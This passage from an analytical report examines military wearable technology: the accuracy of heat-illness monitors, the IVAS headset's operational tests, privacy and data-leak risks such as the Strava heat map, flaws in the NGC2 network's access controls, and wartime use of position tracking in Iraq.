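where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For an alarm at 39.5 °C and a soldier at 40.0 °C, this is Φ(−1.47), or about 7 percent. The table gives the chance that the alarm sounds at a given moment.

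| True core temperature | Alarm at 39.5 °C sounds | Alarm at 39.0 °C sounds |
|---|---|---|
| 38.5 °C | 0.1% | 5% |
| 38.8 °C | 1% | 24% |
| 39.2 °C | 15% | 70% |
| 39.6 °C | 59% | 96% |
| 40.0 °C | 93% | over 99% |

If overheated soldiers' temperatures were spread evenly between 39.5 and 40.5 °C, the higher alarm would miss about one in seven of them at any moment. The lower alarm would miss almost none, but it would also sound for about a quarter of soldiers at 38.8 °C. Many healthy soldiers get that hot during hard training, and some go above 39 °C. Checking the estimate every minute helps less than it might seem to, because the estimate for a soldier whose heart beats unusually slowly for his temperature will probably be off by the same amount for the whole march.

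The real miss rate could be higher. Zhao, Li and Bergmann (2026), in *Data-driven estimation of core body temperature during physical activity under heat exposure*, rebuilt the method and tested it on 16 people walking on treadmills and 13 people cycling. It detected 71 percent of readings at or above 38.0 °C during walking and 33 percent during cycling. With the spread and bias they found for walking, an alarm at 39.5 °C would miss a soldier at 40.0 °C about 14 percent of the time instead of 7. They refitted the model to these small groups, so they tested the method rather than the Army's own version.

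More sensors help in some cases. In the same comparison, a model that added chest skin temperature detected 77 percent of the high readings during walking and 81 percent during cycling. CORE, a commercial sensor, was no more accurate than the heart-rate method. In *Reliability and Validity of the CORE Sensor to Assess Core Body Temperature*, only 51 percent of CORE's values were within 0.3 °C of a rectal thermometer under low to moderate heat.

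### Adding a wobble

Temperature alone doesn't identify heatstroke, so Army researchers also looked for staggering, a sign of trouble in the brain that often appears when a person is close to collapse. Buller, Bursey and Galer, on a blog of the medical publisher BMJ, describe a chest-worn monitor, the Heat Illness Prevention System (HIPS), that estimates temperature and detects staggering. They recorded more than 1,800 people in over 3,400 runs and marches, and six of them had heatstroke. An alarm based on both signs would have sounded at least 3.5 minutes before each collapse, with false alarms in 6.1 percent of the other records.

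An alarm based only on estimated temperature would have had to flag about 27 percent of the other records to catch all six half a minute before they collapsed. Adding the wobble reduced that to about 1 percent. Two of the six had estimates of only about 39.2 °C when they collapsed, so an alarm set at 39.5 °C would have missed them. Medics later measured more than 41 °C in all six, although their temperatures may have risen in the meantime.

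At the 3.5-minute setting there were about 35 false alarms for every heatstroke. That rate is easier to accept here than it would be for a cue that marks people as enemies, because the response is to walk over and talk to a soldier, who may turn out to be mildly ill or injured. The alarm caught all six heatstroke cases, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy. The researchers chose the threshold to catch those six, and an alarm that missed 40 percent of cases would still catch six in a row about one time in 20. The wobble detector also needs a regular stride, so it suits runs and marches better than fighting through a building.

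### Heat monitoring in use

By early 2024 Buller's team had sampled data from 14,000 troops. The Marine Corps had used HIPS since 2021 during the Crucible, a three-day exercise at the end of recruit training at Parris Island. *Wearable device helps predict heat illness during intense training* (South, 2024) reports that one phone app can follow up to 500 people and shows their condition in green, yellow and red. At a false-alarm rate of 6.1 percent, a 500-person march would produce about 30 false alarms, so a unit needs enough staff to check them.

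The devices' effect on heatstroke is unclear. Military Times' *Military heatstroke cases still on the rise as units push tech, awareness* (2026) reports that US military cases rose from 407 in 2023 to 471 in 2024 and 518 in 2025. Dave DeGroot, who directs the Army Heat Center, said the devices could detect heatstroke up to 12 minutes sooner than conventional observation. That figure is not comparable with the 3.5 minutes above, which is measured back from collapse.

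The rise in heatstroke does not show that the monitors failed, because many units don't use them and, as an epidemiologist who worked on the figures suggested, medics may be recognising more cases. Total heat illnesses fell slightly, from 2,859 to 2,751. Chance alone could explain the increase in heatstroke from 2024 to 2025, though probably not the increase since 2023. To find out whether monitoring helps, the services would have to compare similar training companies with and without it. They should measure how hot casualties become and how soon cooling starts, because an alarm may make heatstroke less severe without reducing the number of cases.

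### Infection and injury

The Pentagon used commercial rings and watches to look for signs of infection during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Real-time infection prediction with wearable physiological monitoring and AI* (Conroy, Silva and colleagues, 2022) describes a service that covered 9,381 personnel and continuously updated each wearer's infection risk score from June 2020 to April 2021. A randomly chosen infected person had a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected person about 82 percent of the time. On average, scores rose 2.3 days before the diagnostic test.

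Two days could matter in a barracks or on a ship, since people can spread the virus before they feel ill. A false warning does little harm if it leads only to a test. But in the field, poor sleep, altitude and hard marches also change resting heart rate, so the same software might produce many more false warnings.

Evidence on injury sensors is thinner. The US Army offered $999,000 in prizes for sensors that help medics decide whom to treat first, and received 198 submissions. Hepburn reports in *Accelerating Lifesaving Tech Through the Army's Innovation Engine* that six companies tried their products with soldiers in a mass-casualty exercise in Poland in May 2026. Evaluators wanted to know whether the sensors could identify internal bleeding and other conditions that are hard to detect early. An exercise can show whether a medic can attach a sensor quickly and whether its data get through,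 but it is a poor test of detecting bleeding because the people playing casualties have not lost any blood.

### Stress, morale and loyalty

A thermometer can show whether a temperature estimate is right, but a stress estimate is harder to check. Fear makes the heart speed up and the hands sweat, but so does climbing a hill. Software that recognises stress in a person sitting in a laboratory may still confuse it with exercise on patrol. Lost sleep is easier to measure and would often be more useful for a commander to know about.

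No known bodily measurement identifies morale or loyalty. To train software to recognise disloyalty, developers would need examples of soldiers known to be loyal or disloyal. Superiors would probably supply these labels, so the software would be trained to predict whom they distrust. The polygraph, an older technology, measures breathing, sweating and blood pressure while someone answers questions. In 2003 the US National Research Council concluded that it was not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees for security risks.

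In July 2022 a research institute in Hefei, China, announced software that it claimed could analyse Communist Party members' faces and brain waves to judge how receptive they were to political education. The announcement soon disappeared from the internet. China's military press has also described wristbands that are supposed to help assess soldiers' psychological state. These reports show that some Chinese institutions are interested in such measurements, but not that the measurements are accurate. Even a system that can't detect loyalty can affect behaviour, because soldiers who believe it works will try to look enthusiastic.

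### One reading, three users

Suppose a monitor estimates a soldier's core temperature at 39.2 °C, 12 kilometres into a march. A medic might make him rest, cool him and measure his temperature properly. His squad leader might give his machine gun to someone else or take him off the next patrol. The battalion commander might see that only four of her 500 soldiers are shown as yellow or red, conclude that the battalion has strength to spare and order it to march faster.

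Her decision may be reasonable. *Preparation for Training in the Heat Season* (2025), a guest editorial in the US military's medical surveillance journal, notes that units accept a higher risk of heat illness because they have to train in conditions like those where they may deploy. But the data that protect a soldier can also help a commander find out how far she can push the others. A green symbol describes a soldier's condition at the current pace and does not mean that he would be safe at a faster one.

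The estimate suits the battalion commander better than the medic in one respect, because individual errors partly cancel out in a large group. Lignier and colleagues recommend using it for groups because it varies so much between individuals. But an average hides a soldier in danger. If 99 soldiers are at 38.3 °C and one is at 40.2 °C, the average still rounds to 38.3 °C. Errors shared by the whole group don't cancel out either. The estimates for the Royal Marines recruits were on average too high in one group and too low in the other, so a commander who compared two such companies could rest the wrong one.

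Each user therefore needs different information. The medic needs the estimate, its recent trend and its margin of error. The squad leader needs to know whom to check now. The battalion commander needs to know how many soldiers are fit for the task, which rarely requires names or heart rates. If a language model condenses the readings into "second company can continue", it is giving advice as well as reporting status, and the commander should be able to see the numbers and assumptions behind that advice.

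### Consent, privacy and incentives

The US military bars superiors from influencing whether their subordinates volunteer as research subjects. Once the army issues a monitor as equipment, however, a commander can order soldiers to wear it, so a signature on a consent form means little. The army can still let soldiers choose whether to allow uses of their data that the mission doesn't require, such as keeping it for research or giving it to the manufacturer.

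Soldiers also have less medical privacy than civilians. US health-privacy rules allow military clinics to tell commanders what they need to know to judge a soldier's fitness for duty, with tighter limits on mental-health information. These rules mainly cover clinics, insurers and firms that work for them. They may not cover a sergeant who collects soldiers' heart rates on his phone, even though the data could reveal an illness, heavy drinking or a pregnancy before the soldier has told a doctor. The army would have to set its own limits on who may open the data, for what purpose and for how long.

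Soldiers have reasons to evade or manipulate monitoring. Someone close to finishing a selection course may fear a red reading more than heatstroke. He can slow down before a checkpoint, loosen the strap or lend the monitor to a friend. Another soldier might run on the spot to earn a rest. A loose fit and some tattoos can also interfere with a watch's readings, so a missing signal does not prove cheating. The safest response to a missing signal is to check on the soldier, as for a red reading.

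If every alarm ends a candidate's course, candidates will hide their readings, and the most determined, who may be most at risk, will try hardest. An army could instead promise another attempt to anyone medics pull out because of heat, and keep the readings out of promotion files. Soldiers who expect their superiors to watch them also change how they work, as in the model of the captain's video feed.

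Comfort affects acceptance too. Lignier and colleagues, citing a study of soldiers, note that chest straps can be cumbersome and uncomfortable to wear regularly. Soldiers may accept a comfortable watch but still object to their battalion commander seeing its readings. A useful survey would ask separately about each recipient and each use of the data. It would also guarantee anonymity, since soldiers may not criticise a device their commander likes.

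### What Strava revealed

Fitness data can endanger a unit by revealing its location, even when nobody opens a medical file. In November 2017 Strava, the company behind an app for recording and sharing runs and bicycle rides, published a world map of its users' combined activity, without names. Two months later an Australian student, Nathan Ruser, pointed out that it showed the outlines of military bases in places such as Syria and Afghanistan. Few local people used the app, so soldiers' jogging routes stood out as bright lines on a dark map. In August 2018 the Pentagon banned the use of location-tracking features on phones, watches and similar devices in operational areas.

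Later cases exposed individuals. In 2022 an Israeli research group reported that someone had uploaded fake running routes inside Israeli bases, which made Strava list real users who had exercised there. In 2024 Le Monde used bodyguards' Strava profiles to trace the movements of the American, French and Russian presidents. In 2023 a gunman killed the Russian submarine commander Stanislav Rzhitsky during a run in Krasnodar. Rzhitsky had posted his runs on Strava, but nobody has publicly established that the killer used them.

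The pattern of movement exposed the bases even with names removed. An army's own monitoring system could reveal more, since it might combine positions with names, fatigue and illness, and soldiers can't delete it as they can an app. An enemy who obtained such records could learn which company is exhausted or when a ship's crew is falling ill. For heat alarms, the monitor can do the calculation on the soldier's body and send a short warning to a nearby medic, which also gives an enemy fewer radio signals to locate. The army would then not need to store the soldier's route or heart rate in a central database.

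## Operational tests of military headsets

In an operational test, ordinary troops use the equipment on realistic missions, so testers can see whether it helps a unit do its job better. An experiment on a single task can't show this. A display that speeds up a search in a quiet room may be of little use to a soldier with a fogged lens, a low battery and a sore neck after a night march. But testers have less control over causes in an operational test. If a company fails to take a village, the reason may be the headset, the weather or the captain's plan.

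The US Army runs operational tests of its own equipment, while the Pentagon's DOT&E approves the plans, sends observers and publishes an independent assessment. The assessment covers effectiveness (whether a unit can accomplish its missions), suitability (which includes reliability and comfort) and survivability (which includes resistance to hacking and jamming). The Army used many IVAS trials with soldiers to gather feedback for the designers. These trials were not operational tests, and DOT&E did not have to approve their plans.

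### The trials of 2019 to 2021

The first trial took place at Fort Pickett, Virginia, in March 2019, with a commercial HoloLens 2 to which Microsoft had added a thermal sensor and map software. Soldiers and Marines found their way across country, looked for people in the dark, and cleared six rooms of virtual enemies with replica rifles. According to DOT&E, they rated the headset's usefulness favourably in surveys. But the headsets ran on Microsoft's Wi-Fi network, and the testers mainly recorded whether participants completed each task and what they thought of the device. DOT&E recommended a tougher trial, in which platoons with IVAS and a platoon with ordinary equipment would face a strong opposing force. It also recommended testing the headset with communications open, contested and jammed.

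The Army tried the first militarised version of IVAS in late 2020. That December, the Pentagon allowed the Army to buy up to 10,000 headsets of the next version, provided it fixed the problems found so far and verified the fixes. In April 2021, a company of soldiers at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, used the new version on a 48-hour mission, and soldiers compared IVAS with their current equipment in several events.

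The public report omitted the detailed results for security reasons, but its recommendations indicate some of the problems. DOT&E asked for a plan to make the headset more reliable and another for charging its batteries during a 72-hour mission. The Army then postponed its main demonstration from September 2021 to the following spring to correct faults.

### The 2022 demonstration

In May and June 2022, an infantry company at Fort Bragg tested the IVAS 1.0 headset. It ran two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with its current equipment. Soldiers also fired live ammunition on three ranges. On the first, each soldier shot from a fixed position. On the second, pairs moved and covered each other, and on the third, squads manoeuvred. They used each range by day and at night, with IVAS and with their current equipment.

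DOT&E reports that the company was more successful on its missions with the current equipment than with IVAS. On the range for pairs, soldiers with IVAS hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them. The public report does not give hit counts, engagement times, or any results for the other two ranges, so the size of the disadvantage is unknown.

The mission result is weak evidence on its own. If the equipment made no difference and the three missions varied only by chance, the one with current equipment would still come out best one time in three. The soldiers had also presumably used their current equipment for much longer than IVAS. The range provides stronger evidence because many soldiers can repeat the same task with both sets of equipment. The soldiers' complaints that shooting with IVAS was difficult also make it less likely that the result was due to chance.

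DOT&E later stated that it could not determine whether IVAS 1.0 was effective, because the headset was not built to the design the Army intended to mass-produce. This does not invalidate the demonstration's poor results, but they are stronger evidence about IVAS 1.0 than about a headset with better parts.

### Symptoms and acceptance

Most of the soldiers reported at least one physical symptom. Symptoms included disorientation, dizziness, eyestrain, headaches, nausea, neck strain and tunnel vision. Tunnel vision, the feeling that the edges of one's view have disappeared, is different from attentional tunnelling.

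The Army restricted distribution of the full 79-page report on the demonstration, but Bloomberg News obtained a summary. The missions lasted 72 hours. According to the resulting article in Stars and Stripes, more than 80 percent of the soldiers who felt discomfort had symptoms in less than three hours. If just over half of all wearers had symptoms, at least 40 percent of all wearers had them within three hours, or about four soldiers in a squad of nine.

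Doug Bush, then the Army's head of acquisition, said the term "physical impairment" overstated the problem, though he agreed that the Army had to improve comfort and fit. He had a point, since the term covers both a sore neck and disorientation, which is far more dangerous in someone carrying a loaded rifle. The published figures do not separate the two. They also include no symptom rate for the current night-vision goggles, which put weight on the front of the helmet too, so it is unclear how many of the symptoms IVAS added.

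The soldiers also complained about poor vision in low light, limited peripheral vision, display quality, bulk and breakdowns. They had trouble telling friend from foe, which is especially worrying in a device meant to help soldiers shoot faster. They preferred their existing equipment: Nett Warrior (a handheld device with a digital map) and two kinds of night-vision goggles.

In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Army's IVAS headset programme had set no minimum level of soldier acceptance, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them*. He warned that the Army might spend nearly $22 billion on a system that soldiers did not want to use. Without a minimum that could have stopped the purchase, the Army could treat each bad survey as a list of things to fix in the next version.

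### Why breakdowns matter more when everyone wears one

DOT&E distinguishes failures that stop the whole system from failures of a single essential function. The rate of essential-function failures had not improved since the earlier versions. The headset had met its requirement for whole-system failures in March 2022 but did worse in the demonstration. DOT&E also reports a decline on this measure since 2021 yet describes the trend as improving, and the two statements are hard to reconcile.

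The average time between failures is not public, so this example uses an invented figure of 200 hours. If failures occur at a constant average rate, a headset that runs for *M* hours between failures on average has probability e^(−*t*/*M*) of running for *t* hours without one. With *M* at 200 hours, one headset has about a 70 percent chance of running for 72 hours without a failure, but the chance that all nine headsets in a squad do so is only about 4 percent. Raising the squad's chance to 90 percent would require an *M* of about 6,150 hours.

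A squad can manage with eight working maps, but losing IVAS at night is worse than losing a map because the headset also provides night vision. A soldier with separate devices can still see in the dark through his goggles if his Nett Warrior fails.

### Which faults lasted

IVAS 1.1 had a better low-light sensor and software changes to make it more reliable. Microsoft tested these changes in 2023, and DOT&E observed some of the testing, but the Army never ran an operational test of version 1.1.

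In August 2024, two infantry squads tried version 1.2, which had a redesigned display, at Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington. The Army wanted to know whether the new shape worked better with soldiers' weapons, whether the night sensors met the requirements, and whether the network could support robots. DOT&E notes that these trials were not meant to reproduce realistic operational conditions. The Army had planned a realistic assessment of version 1.2 for April 2025 but cancelled the assessment when it ended IVAS.

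The table tracks the main faults. Its last column relies on an Army spokesperson's statement to Task & Purpose and a federal audit, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026).

| Fault | Trials before the demonstration | IVAS 1.0 in the demonstration | Version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-light vision | DOT&E asked for improvements | No improvement | Sufficiently improved according to the Army, still inadequate according to GAO |
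| Weight and fit | Results not public | Bulk and neck strain | Minor improvements according to the Army, still inadequate according to GAO |
| Whole-system failures | Met the requirement in March 2022 | Worse than in March 2022 | Sufficiently improved according to the Army |
| Display and field of view | DOT&E asked for improvements | No improvement | Redesigned, with the field of view cut from 70 to 60 degrees; no public test result |
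| Link to the rifle's thermal sight | DOT&E asked for improvements | No improvement | No public test result |
| Telling friend from foe | Assessed in 2020, result not public | Soldiers complained | No public test result |

The Army and GAO disagree about the headset's night vision, its most important function because it replaces night-vision goggles. They may be using different standards, since a sensor can meet a technical requirement while soldiers still see better through their old goggles. The cancelled assessment could have helped settle the disagreement.

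### Two explanations for the outcome

Almost 10,000 IVAS headsets are going into storage, and GAO blames the way the Army developed them. The Army began production with little evidence from realistic tests, collected soldiers' opinions without adequately acting on them, and produced headsets that users found less useful than their old equipment. Because the headsets are not modular, the Army can't update them or reuse their parts in a later design.

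Carmen Malone, a Pentagon assistant inspector general, told Congress in June 2026 that fast-changing requirements had led the programme to adopt immature technologies, which then caused redesigns, delays and higher costs.

Army officials told Task & Purpose that, after buying the first two versions of the headset, the Army decided not to issue them because of soldiers' feedback and because their reliability was "not acceptable". Version 1.2 had improved enough, according to spokesperson Ellen Lovett, but was "unaffordable to produce at scale".

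The affordability argument is plausible. For fiscal year 2025, the Army requested $255 million for 3,162 version 1.2 headsets, or about $81,000 each. At that price, equipping the 100,000 soldiers it had in mind would cost about $8 billion. A high price is easier to defend if soldiers want the device. But whether $81,000 is too much depends on how much better a squad fights with the headset, and the Army cancelled the assessment that could have measured this.

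The order of decisions supports GAO's criticism. The Pentagon authorised the purchase about a year and a half before the 2022 demonstration. In August 2022, after the demonstration, Bush cleared the Army to begin accepting the first 5,000 sets, partly for units that focus on training. Better soldier feedback could have prevented the waste only if someone had been willing to stop buying because of it.

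Anduril has advertised its successor to IVAS as the product of 260,000 hours of soldier input from IVAS, according to Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (2026). That figure does not show how many faults the company has fixed. GAO also gives IVAS full marks for collecting user feedback in its scorecard.

### Bad headset or bad idea?

Nett Warrior, which the soldiers preferred in the 2022 demonstration, also displays a digital map, so their preference does not show that soldiers are better off without digital information. The demonstration compared a map in front of the eyes with a map in the hand, and it also compared two ways of seeing in the dark. When soldiers shot worse with IVAS, the cause could have been the symbols, the night sensors, the weight or the link to the rifle.

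Some evidence supports the idea. In the summary that Stars and Stripes describes, leaders and soldiers reported that IVAS "enhanced navigation and coordination of unit movements" but did not help them complete their mission. Both can be true, because better navigation and coordination are of limited value to a squad that then hits fewer targets. The praise for navigation is an opinion rather than a measurement, but it is more credible because it came from people who otherwise disliked the headset.

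Tests can settle questions about the hardware fairly directly. To compare optics, soldiers can look for people at known distances at night with both devices. To compare the effects of weight, they can report symptoms every hour with each device. Testers can measure reliability by counting failures and hours of use. These results apply to one version of one product and may not hold for a version with a lighter headset or a better sensor.

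To test the idea itself, the Army would have to keep the hardware the same and change only the information displayed. Some squads could wear a headset with its symbols switched on while others wear the same headset with only night vision, and all would carry Nett Warrior. L3Harris and Anduril have added mapping software to an existing Army goggle, which would suit such a test because soldiers already use it without the software.

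Explaining why soldiers had trouble telling friend from foe requires a similar comparison. If they could not make out a uniform in a dim picture, a better sensor would help. If a friend's symbol appeared in the wrong place or not at all, the fault would lie in the position data or the network, and a sharper picture might not be enough. The published results do not distinguish between these causes.

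The findings on weight, optics and breakdowns are the most relevant to a newer assistant with a language model, because any headset can have the same problems. Power could become a greater problem, since a model that runs on the vest uses the same batteries as the display. The trials provide no evidence about the quality of translation or advice, because DOT&E did not assess either function.

### Trials for Soldier Borne Mission Command

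The Army still uses IVAS hardware in early trials of its successor, SBMC. Lovett said that the Army has about 400 IVAS 1.2 prototypes, which it uses as SBMC surrogates, so the surrogate that soldiers used at Camp Beauregard in August 2025 was presumably one of these. Soldiers' reactions to it can help designers choose features for SBMC, but they can't show whether the headsets from Anduril, Rivet or Elbit are comfortable or reliable.

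The Army has replaced the cancelled assessment with what GAO calls continuous operational assessments, in which brigades use version 1.2 and give feedback. GAO approves because the designers can use the feedback early. But the approach could repeat a weakness of the 2019 trial if the Army collects opinions without comparing how well units perform with and without the headset.

Soldiers have also used the surrogates on patrols with border agents at the Mexican border. These patrols are real operations and probably a good test of batteries and comfort over a long shift, but no enemy shoots at the soldiers or jams their signals. The Army has published no results from the patrols.

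In the most recent trial, in early August 2026, Army Rangers tried Anduril's own equipment at the company's Seattle site. Anduril's Quay Barnett told DefenseScoop the conditions were "field-like". Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Upgraded Tech For SBMC Phase 2* also reported the trial, but like DefenseScoop it was covering Anduril's update, so it does not independently confirm how the equipment performed.

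The public has heard the Rangers' opinions only through the company. Even glowing quotes would not be strong evidence, because the company owned both the site and the headsets and has not described any comparison with the Rangers' usual goggles. Rangers are also more experienced than most infantry soldiers, so they may cope better with a complicated device or be harder to impress.

Anduril is already replacing the night-vision design that was tested, and IVAS did badly at night vision. The tests of the redesigned version in early 2027 will therefore matter more than the earlier ones. DOT&E has said it will cover SBMC in its future annual reports, which should provide an account from outside the company.

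### Who could see what on the command network

A headset that passes every test of comfort and optics can still show information to the wrong person. The Army found this kind of problem in a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), software that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. NGC2 is built around Lattice, software that Anduril also wants to use in its headset. The Army plans to connect Nett Warrior devices to NGC2.

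On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo about its security, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing." Breaking Defense first reported on the memo, and Reuters, which also saw it, quoted it in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). Any authorised user could open every application and all data, whatever their security clearance or need, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also ran third-party applications that the Army had not checked. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that the Army still needed to assess.

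In a real unit, such a system would leave the army unable to decide who could see what. A private could read the battalion's plans, and a captain could look into any squad's data without the squad finding out. After an incident, investigators could not establish who had seen a warning. An enemy who obtained one account or device would gain access to everything. Chiulli thought an enemy could obtain lasting, undetectable access, and wanted the Army to treat the system as "very high risk".

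The Army replied that it had dealt with the problems. Leonel Garciga, its chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the Army's security process had helped the programme office and the company sort the vulnerabilities and "put mitigations in place" (Collins, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, 2025). Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir, its partner, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said Lattice already had the missing features and the company had since turned them on (Washington Technology, *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time*, 2025).

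This is plausible, because early prototypes often lack access controls, and switching on existing ones can be quick. But everyone who said the problems were solved was either responsible for the system or selling it. Army Under Secretary Mike Obadal complained that Chiulli should have raised the concerns in a conversation instead of a memo. A conversation may get faults fixed sooner, but it leaves no record that anyone can later use to check the fixes.

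The demonstrations of the time could not have revealed the access fault, because firing exercises measure speed. Anduril boasted that soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, had fired 26 howitzer missions with the new software, and that they fired within seconds while a crew with older equipment had delays. To check access, testers have to log in as a low-ranking soldier and try to open files restricted to senior officers.

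By August 2026, the Army was putting every application through code scans and a risk assessment before soldiers used it, officials told Axios (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). In a recent test, monitoring software detected one application behaving strangely and automatically isolated it. These measures address the problem of unchecked applications, but the officials' published remarks are less specific about what each rank can open and whether the system records that access.

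During the Army's large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, poor connections temporarily cut some soldiers off from parts of NGC2, and some kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets. An earlier version required soldiers to type long passwords with gloves on in moving vehicles. They can now log in just once, which is much more practical, but an enemy who captures a logged-in tablet may see whatever its owner could see. Limits on each user's access therefore become more important.

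There is still little independent evidence on the fixes. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes the Army test command's evaluation of an NGC2 trial in January and February 2026. The evaluators found that the communications equipment worked well, although the trial had not pushed it to its limits. They left a vulnerability review and tests with a weak or missing network to later events.

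## Position sharing and digital maps in war

Armies have already used several parts of a worn assistant in combat. US forces shared positions automatically in Iraq in 2003 and wore computers with eyepieces there in 2007, and Ukrainian forces use shared maps and live drone video. None of these systems included a language model that advised soldiers, but they are the closest wartime evidence on whether sharing information shifts decisions to junior leaders, as Alberts and Hayes expected, or to senior officers who can watch, as Singer feared.

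### Position sharing in Iraq in 2003

Shortly before the invasion, the US Army fitted trackers to many of its vehicles. Each tracker combined a satellite navigation receiver, a digital map and a satellite link. It sent out the vehicle's position and showed the positions of other vehicles with trackers. Tiron reports in *Army blue force tracking tough sell* that soldiers at first dismissed the trackers as an unnecessary burden. Nextgov's *Blue Force Tracking gains ground* (2004) reports that two days before the war, a battalion commander and his crew were still pasting laminated paper maps together inside their armoured vehicle.

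A tracker helped a commander change his plan at a bridge over the Euphrates without waiting for an order. *Network Centric Warfare Case Study* (Tisserand, 2006) describes how Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone's battalion seized the bridge, about 30 kilometres from Baghdad, by 16:30 on 2 April. Marcone expected to hold it for about four hours, until another brigade crossed. That brigade had taken a new route, got stuck and turned back. Marcone did not know this, but he saw its symbols moving the wrong way on the tracker and worked out that it would not arrive before morning. He sent his companies up to five kilometres out to prepare a proper defence. Iraqi forces attacked from about 20:00 until 05:30, and the delayed brigade began to cross at about 08:45.

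This is what Alberts and Hayes predicted. Marcone knew what his superiors wanted, saw what a neighbouring unit was doing and acted on his own. But he commanded a battalion, not a squad. His brigade had also received a report that Iraqi commandos were approaching, which was a good reason to prepare a defence even without the tracker. The claim that he could not have reacted in time without it rests on an interview with him.

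A few days later, Colonel Perkins drove his brigade into Baghdad and asked to stay there. His superiors, who could see his vehicles on the map and talk to him by satellite radio, agreed. Tisserand believes the information made them bolder. It is less clear whether they trusted Perkins's judgement or saw enough to prefer his plan themselves. They watched closely without taking over, but Tisserand warns that such networks could "empower micromanagers".

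The network also changed how orders and reports travelled. One brigade commander used the tracker to send written orders and map drawings to battalions beyond the range of his radio. Many commanders stopped waiting for their staffs to compare several plans, and chose one by talking to each other. Speech remained essential because a symbol on the map showed only a unit's location. Lieutenant General William Wallace, who commanded the corps, considered spoken reports his most important information because he learned from them what his subordinates thought their units could do. The maps showed friendly units much better than enemy ones. According to AFCEA, the two kinds of information were on separate networks.

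### Why British and American users disagreed

British forces received the same tracker but found it much less useful. In *A Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (Office of Force Transformation, 2005), commanders and staff estimated how much of the improvement from all their new equipment came from the tracker. The average was 58 percent among eight Americans and 12 percent among 21 Britons.

These are opinions from small groups, but the difference has plausible causes. The British had 47 trackers for about 34,000 troops, or roughly one for every 720. Some troops received theirs only five days before the invasion, with an hour or two of training. The British also operated over about 70 kilometres, a distance at which their radios worked well. Some American units were up to 200 kilometres forward and lost radio contact for days, so the tracker's satellite messages were sometimes their only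 link. The tracker was therefore most valuable where other communications had failed, but it would not fill that gap for an army whose enemy can also jam the satellite link.

Habit also affected whether units used the tracker. A British brigade had planned to use it while taking over positions from US Marines. After the Marines came under attack, both forces ignored the tracker and sent liaison officers, as they were used to doing. Another Marine unit, which had only one tracker, abandoned it.

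Most interviewees thought trackers were most useful at company level and would probably distract leaders below it. This is a reason for caution about giving every private a map, but few interviewees had seen trackers used below company level, so their view was a prediction. The symbols could also show a unit in the wrong place. Some British units put the tracker in the commander's vehicle, so when he drove to headquarters for a briefing, the unit's symbol moved with him while his soldiers stayed behind.

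The Pentagon office that commissioned both studies had the job of promoting networked warfare, so it had an interest in a favourable result. The British comparison includes users who saw little benefit, which makes the second study more credible. RAND also compared a networked Stryker brigade, which rides in eight-wheeled armoured vehicles, with a light infantry brigade. The Stryker brigade made decisions faster and did better against its opponents, but these were training exercises, and the two brigades differed in vehicles and organisation as well as networks.

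The invasion also included an early example of remote advice. After Iraqi explosives damaged a bridge at Al Kifl, Army engineers showed it over a satellite video link to specialists in the United States, who calculated how much weight it could carry and suggested repairs. A soldier wearing an AI assistant might similarly send a picture and receive an answer. But the engineers at the bridge were qualified to judge the advice and could question the people who had prepared it.

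### Land Warrior in Iraq in 2007

Land Warrior brought the shared map to soldiers on foot. It consisted of a small computer, a radio, satellite navigation and an eyepiece the soldier could flip out of the way. *The Land Warrior Soldier System* (Clifton and Copeland, 2008) reports that the Army approved the need for it in 1993 and ended the programme in fiscal year 2007. It attributes the early failures to immature technology, poor acceptance by users and weak support from senior leaders. The 4th Battalion, 9th Infantry still took the system to Iraq in 2007 and used it there for 15 months.

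Most of the battalion did not wear Land Warrior. *Land Warrior Battle Brief* (2007) reports that the Army delivered just over 200 systems, divided between soldiers on foot and vehicle crews, and kept changing the components on the soldiers' advice. Defense Industry Daily notes that the version that proved useful was slimmed down. A later version had a separate configuration for squad leaders and above. The Army had therefore moved away from giving everyone the same equipment, and soldiers without the system did not have to carry its weight.

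That weight remained the main complaint. *Land Warrior Still Needs Some Work* (2008), based on time spent with the battalion in Iraq, reports mixed reviews, including frustration at carrying an extra 17 pounds (nearly 8 kilograms). Yet the system won over many of its critics, who seem to have most valued knowing where they and everyone else were. "We never got lost," Staff Sergeant Matt Dodge said in SoldierMod's *Land Warrior*. In a later trial with missions modelled on the battalion's, soldiers liked flipping down the eyepiece to find comrades they could not see, according to the U.S. Army's *EXFOR Soldiers test Land Warrior System*.

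Some of this praise comes from people with a stake in the system. Dodge was by then helping to prepare its next users, and the Army's own news service reported after two months that the equipment had exceeded expectations. The Pentagon's testing office also found that Land Warrior made units more effective, especially at night, though the Army sent it to Iraq before finishing its operational test. Demand from another unit is further evidence in its favour. In May 2008, the U.S. Army's *Army to Equip Brigade with 'Land Warrior'* (2008) announced that the Army had approved a request to equip a whole brigade the following year.

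Land Warrior gave its wearers a radio, satellite navigation and a map all at once, so the map may not account for all of the benefit. *High Tech Uniforms Finally Heading to War* (2006) reports that most US soldiers on foot had no radio at the time, so a cheaper radio and navigation receiver might have provided much of the benefit. Land Warrior's own radio had limited range and uneven sound quality, and squads and platoons did not use it as their main way to talk. Soldiers today would gain less from a new headset if they already have good radios and phones with maps.

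Land Warrior supports the first half of Alberts and Hayes's argument, that a network can give junior leaders information that only their superiors used to have. These accounts do not record whether squad leaders then made more decisions, or whether captains used the symbols to direct them.

### Shared maps and live video in Ukraine

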